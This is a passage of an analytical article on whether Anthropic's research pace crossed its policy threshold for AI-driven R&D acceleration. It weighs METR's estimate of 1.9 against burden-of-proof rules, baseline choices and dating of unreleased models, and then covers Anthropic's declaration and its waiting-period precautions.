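That is a reasonable concern, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". It also describes critics who doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR takes no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies have given it access to their models. This dependence could make METR too gentle, though its conclusions went further than Anthropic's own public report.

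### Had the July models already crossed?

On the same day, METR separately published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report. METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold, which it describes as an early warning.

Part of the disagreement comes from Anthropic's own numbers. Anthropic had publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report, which is too close to 2 to support a confident public statement that the threshold had not been crossed. METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

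Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations nevertheless lean towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July. This is compatible with METR's conclusion, because a crossing with a probability of, for example, 40% is plausible even though it is less likely than not.

### What an estimate of 1.9 settles

Whether METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 means the threshold has been crossed depends on the burden of proof. If Anthropic has to show that the pace has doubled, the answer is no, because the whole interval would have to lie above 2. If the best estimate decides, the answer is still no, but only narrowly, because that estimate is 1.9. If the company has to treat the threshold as crossed until the evidence rules it out, the answer is yes, because the interval extends well above 2.

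The uncertainty is larger on the upper side, so the true ratio is only slightly less likely to be above 2 than below it. If the ratio is equally likely to be above or below 1.9 and has a 95% chance of being within the interval, the chance that it is 2 or more is about 40%. Under the cost-ratio rule, Anthropic should therefore act if missing a crossing would be at least 1.5 times as bad as declaring one too early. It is hard to argue that a miss would be less serious than that, because the threshold is meant to give early warning of AI progress that people might not be able to control.

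Someone with strong earlier doubts could reasonably give a lower probability. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the earlier evidence would have to divide the odds by 66 to lower the chance of a crossing from 40% to 1%.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR attributes most of the present acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in research, although it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts the share at about 80%. This easily meets the policy's requirement that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

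The share of the increase caused by AI also affects whether the pace has doubled at all, because the policy makes two comparisons. Progress is now 1.9 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would now be 1.18 times as fast as before, and the actual pace is only 1.6 times that.

If the pace that Anthropic "would expect" without AI means the pace it would reach today, this is the relevant figure. With an AI share of 80%, the total slope ratio would then have to reach 2.67 before the threshold applied, and the chance of that is about 5% on the same reading of METR's interval. If the phrase means a continuation of the old trend, the relevant figure is 1.9 and the chance is 40%. Anthropic would have to clarify which comparison it means, because more data on AECI would not resolve this difference.

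In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that the threshold has already been crossed. She summarises the policy as requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI to be a plausible cause. On that reading, the only reason to doubt that the threshold has been crossed is the gap between 1.9 and 2, which seems small given METR's judgement of "around twice". Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

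Staff surveys leave the size of AI's contribution uncertain. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. If the speed of progress scales with productivity to the power of 0.19, as Anthropic's estimate for Mythos Preview implies, a twelvefold gain would make progress 1.6 times as fast. This matches the figure from METR's 80%, but the agreement is weak evidence because the survey answers came from interviews and informal polls, and a power of 0.28 would turn the same answers into a doubling.

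### Which choices move the answer

The estimate of 1.9 depends on a breakpoint in October 2025, a baseline before it, and a set of models that includes unreleased ones. Reasonable alternatives give figures on both sides of the threshold:

| Comparison | Pace relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| The estimate in the Haiku card, without the latest internal models | about 1.7 |
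| A baseline 10% faster, if Anthropic's early progress was unusually slow | 1.7 |
| The pace Anthropic would reach today without AI, with AI's share at 80% | 1.6 |
| The pace before April 2024, if Epoch AI's 90% increase also applied to Anthropic | 3.6 |

The last row is only a rough indication, because Epoch AI's figure covers the best models from all companies. But it shows how much the July change of baseline matters. Compared with a pace from before 2024, Anthropic's recent progress would be far more than twice as fast, and the only open question would be how much of it AI had caused.

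A slow start has the opposite effect. If Anthropic was catching up with its competitors after October 2025, or had an unlucky series of models before then, part of the ratio reflects a weak baseline. The policy partly guards against this by using the fastest extended period without much AI help as the baseline. To find it, an analyst would have to compare several earlier periods, each covering at least three model generations, and use the one with the steepest slope. But the steepest of several noisy slopes will tend to overstate the true rate of progress, which would make it slightly too hard to declare a crossing.

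The usual interval is also too narrow if the analysts chose October 2025 because the trend in scores seemed to change then, as with the temperature records.

Anthropic finished training its latest unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Including them is right if the threshold concerns progress inside the company, because a model can speed up research there long before customers can use it. But every model then has to be dated the same way. Suppose AECI rose by 19 points in a year and the old pace was 10 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. If the analyst dated the last model by the end of its training and the earlier ones by their release two months after training, the true interval would be 14 months and the ratio would fall to 1.6.

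### One jump or a faster trend?

Some sceptics accept that Mythos Preview was a large advance but doubt that progress has become faster since. Mowshowitz says that someone who looks only at the public models can argue that the pace was unchanged apart from one step at Mythos. A single step could have an ordinary explanation, such as a decision to build an unusually large model. METR's finding that compute growth did not accelerate is evidence against a larger model as the explanation, but not against a one-off improvement in training methods.

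A single jump in the index can produce a slope ratio of 1.9 even if progress has not become permanently faster. Suppose the index rises by 10 points a year, apart from one jump of 8 points six months after the breakpoint. If models appear evenly over the year and the earlier line is well established, the fitted slope after the breakpoint is 19 points a year.

Results from later models can distinguish between the two explanations. In this example, the ratio stops rising about ten months after the breakpoint and falls to about 1.6 after two years. If the pace really has changed, the ratio stays near 1.9. So far the evidence favours a change of pace, because adding models from the summer and autumn of 2026 raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. But that rise is small compared with METR's interval, and it came from models that outsiders can't test.

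Other sceptics doubt the index itself. AECI could rise faster than general ability if Anthropic trained its models for the kinds of tasks in its own benchmarks. An independent organisation could check for this by giving the unreleased models new tasks that Anthropic had never seen. If the models' scores matched the AECI trend, the acceleration would be hard to dismiss as a product of the company's tests. Naam's objection to automatically graded tests also applies, since METR warns that AECI favours verifiable work.

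### A declaration based on expectation

Anthropic made its declaration five days after METR's report, in a second amendment to its prospectus. The company said it had not relied on what it had observed from current models and was still assessing the data. A day earlier, in the system card for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

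The policy allows a declaration based on expectation, so Anthropic doesn't have to wait for benchmark scores to confirm a doubling. But the declaration doesn't resolve the dispute over the observed pace, and it is even harder for outsiders to examine than METR's estimate. Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Its forecasts are among the material that METR saw but could not publish. Without a figure and a date (for example, a pace of 2.2 times the baseline by March 2027), nobody will be able to tell later whether the forecast was right.

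McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stands against the policy. The analysis apparently had not appeared by mid-November, and Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

The declaration does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development activity at this stage and to use AI to look for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans more security research and systematic tests of its models' alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals their developers intend. The policy includes more demanding measures only as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

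Further measures came on 30 November, when the company's chief executive published an essay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. It has also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January.

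Amodei describes the postponement as a precaution and recommends a longer waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Neither measure requires knowing whether the true ratio is 1.9 or 2.1. The waiting period directly slows the feedback from one model to the next, which is the process the threshold was meant to detect. It could also make that process harder to measure. If the delays lower AECI's slope, a later ratio below 2 might be a result of the precautions, and an analyst who ignored them could mistake it for evidence that the declaration had been a false alarm.
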